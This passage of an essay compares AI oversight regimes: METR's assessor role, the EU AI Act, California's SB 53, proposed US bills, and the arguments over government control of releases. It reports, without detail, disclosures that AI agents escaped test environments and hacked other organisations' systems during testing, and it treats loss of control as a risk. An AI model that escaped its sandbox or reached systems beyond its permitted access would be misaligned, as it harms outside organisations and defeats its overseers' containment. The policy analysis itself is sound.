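Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners. Examiners work for a government agency that can punish a bank for misleading them, and the law gives them access. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and its only power is to publish what it finds. But neither the president nor a minister chose METR, so it is better protected from political pressure than an examiner would be. Working in both companies also lets METR compare them, although a danger it overlooks in one is more likely to go unnoticed in the other.

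### Europe's binding law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. The duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of these models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice gives the details. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

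The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The investigations would be the first serious test of the Commission's powers. The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents. If they are right,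 the Act has a serious gap, because developers often discover dangerous behaviour during testing. But a court might decide that hacking other organisations' systems was no longer just testing.

The investigations could also make companies less candid, because the Commission knows about the incidents from the companies' own disclosures. The Commission could reduce this problem by punishing failures to report more heavily than the incidents themselves. Hiding an incident would then be riskier than reporting it, as seems to have become the case at French reactors.

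European regulators have little to lose from being strict, because nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The East German experts who refused thalidomide were likewise judging a foreign drug. Being strict with Mistral, the leading French developer, would be harder, since France's public investment bank has put money into it. American pressure could also soften enforcement, because the US government has threatened tariffs over European rules for technology companies.

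### California and Congress

California's SB 53 requires AI companies to disclose information about safety and protects whistleblowers, though only some employees are covered. The law applies most fully to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Neither China's filing system nor the American early-access framework appears to cover internal use.

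The law lets companies write a weak framework, but it makes the commitments they publish enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million for each breach. If DeepSeek's policy came under the same law, the company could be fined for ignoring its own tiers.

Congress has not passed anything comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to test frontier models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

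- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models cause to others without being told to. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

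The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei has asked for, and is the only one of the three that could directly slow a race. It has one Republican backer, and most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Developers a few months apart in the race could release several generations of models in that time.

### Arguments over closer control

An essay in the Cairo Review calls the US approach to AI companies "soft nationalization". In its account, the government first learns what companies are building, then attaches conditions to releases, and finally ties the companies' work to its military and intelligence needs, all while leaving them in private hands. The essay predicts that Washington will take them over only after a crisis, such as a sudden Chinese breakthrough.

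People who want more control argue that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether its product is safe to sell. Just Security argues that the June order lays a good foundation by creating a government test for dangerous capabilities, but wastes it by letting developers opt out. The NSA also knows more than any private company about how foreign governments attack computers. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide shows how much good one sceptical official can do with the legal power to block a product.

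Opponents worry about what else officials would do with that power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whoever takes office next. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with such groups, warns that under secret rules a president could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. Officials could also sell approvals, as a drug regulator in China did.

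Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes a different objection, that limits on American releases slow American companies and help Chinese ones win customers abroad. The Cairo Review adds that customers who fear losing a model overnight may switch to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which no government can turn off. A safety measure that moved users to models without filters could do more harm than good. The eighteen-day shutdown was probably too short to cause much of this, but a second or third might.

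Much of this criticism is about secrecy and discretion, which a good law could address. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want the government to be able to block dangerous models under published rules, and the Center would add court review. The James Madison Institute's objection is harder to answer, because officials can misuse a well-written law too. But courts and open records would make misuse riskier for them, and the Fable order had very little of either.

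Control over releases would also miss some of the danger, because the models that hacked other organisations did so during testing, before any official would have had to approve their release. If loss of control is the main risk, what assessors can see while a company trains and tests a model matters more than a licence to release it. The September accord covers more of training and testing than the June order does, although it is weaker in every other way.

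### What refusal costs in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels

| | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for the Fable order, four months from the accord to minimum standards | Three months from signature to force | Over five years from proposal to enforcement |
| Disclosure | Accord published, early-access framework secret | Companies publish frameworks and model reports | Most documents go to the Commission |
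| Outside testing | Government tests and invited assessors, if companies agree | None required | The Commission can test models or appoint experts |
| Cost of refusing | No set penalty, but possible loss of contracts or export rights | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 percent of turnover, and loss of the European market |

Europe's maximum fine is far larger than California's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so Europe could fine it more than $12 billion for one infringement. California's maximum for one violation is about equal to Alphabet's revenue for 80 seconds. A company that cares about its reputation may still obey California's law, but the fine alone would not persuade it to.

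The federal government's penalties are the hardest to predict, which makes its requests hard to refuse. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a federal request, although there was no order or stated penalty. Companies would probably also comply with requests unrelated to safety, and the public might never hear about them.

Unlike DeepSeek, American companies can protect themselves by taking the government to court, and they sometimes win. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and is still in business. It could refuse partly because it had millions of other customers. A laboratory inside a single national project would have the government as both its owner and its only customer.
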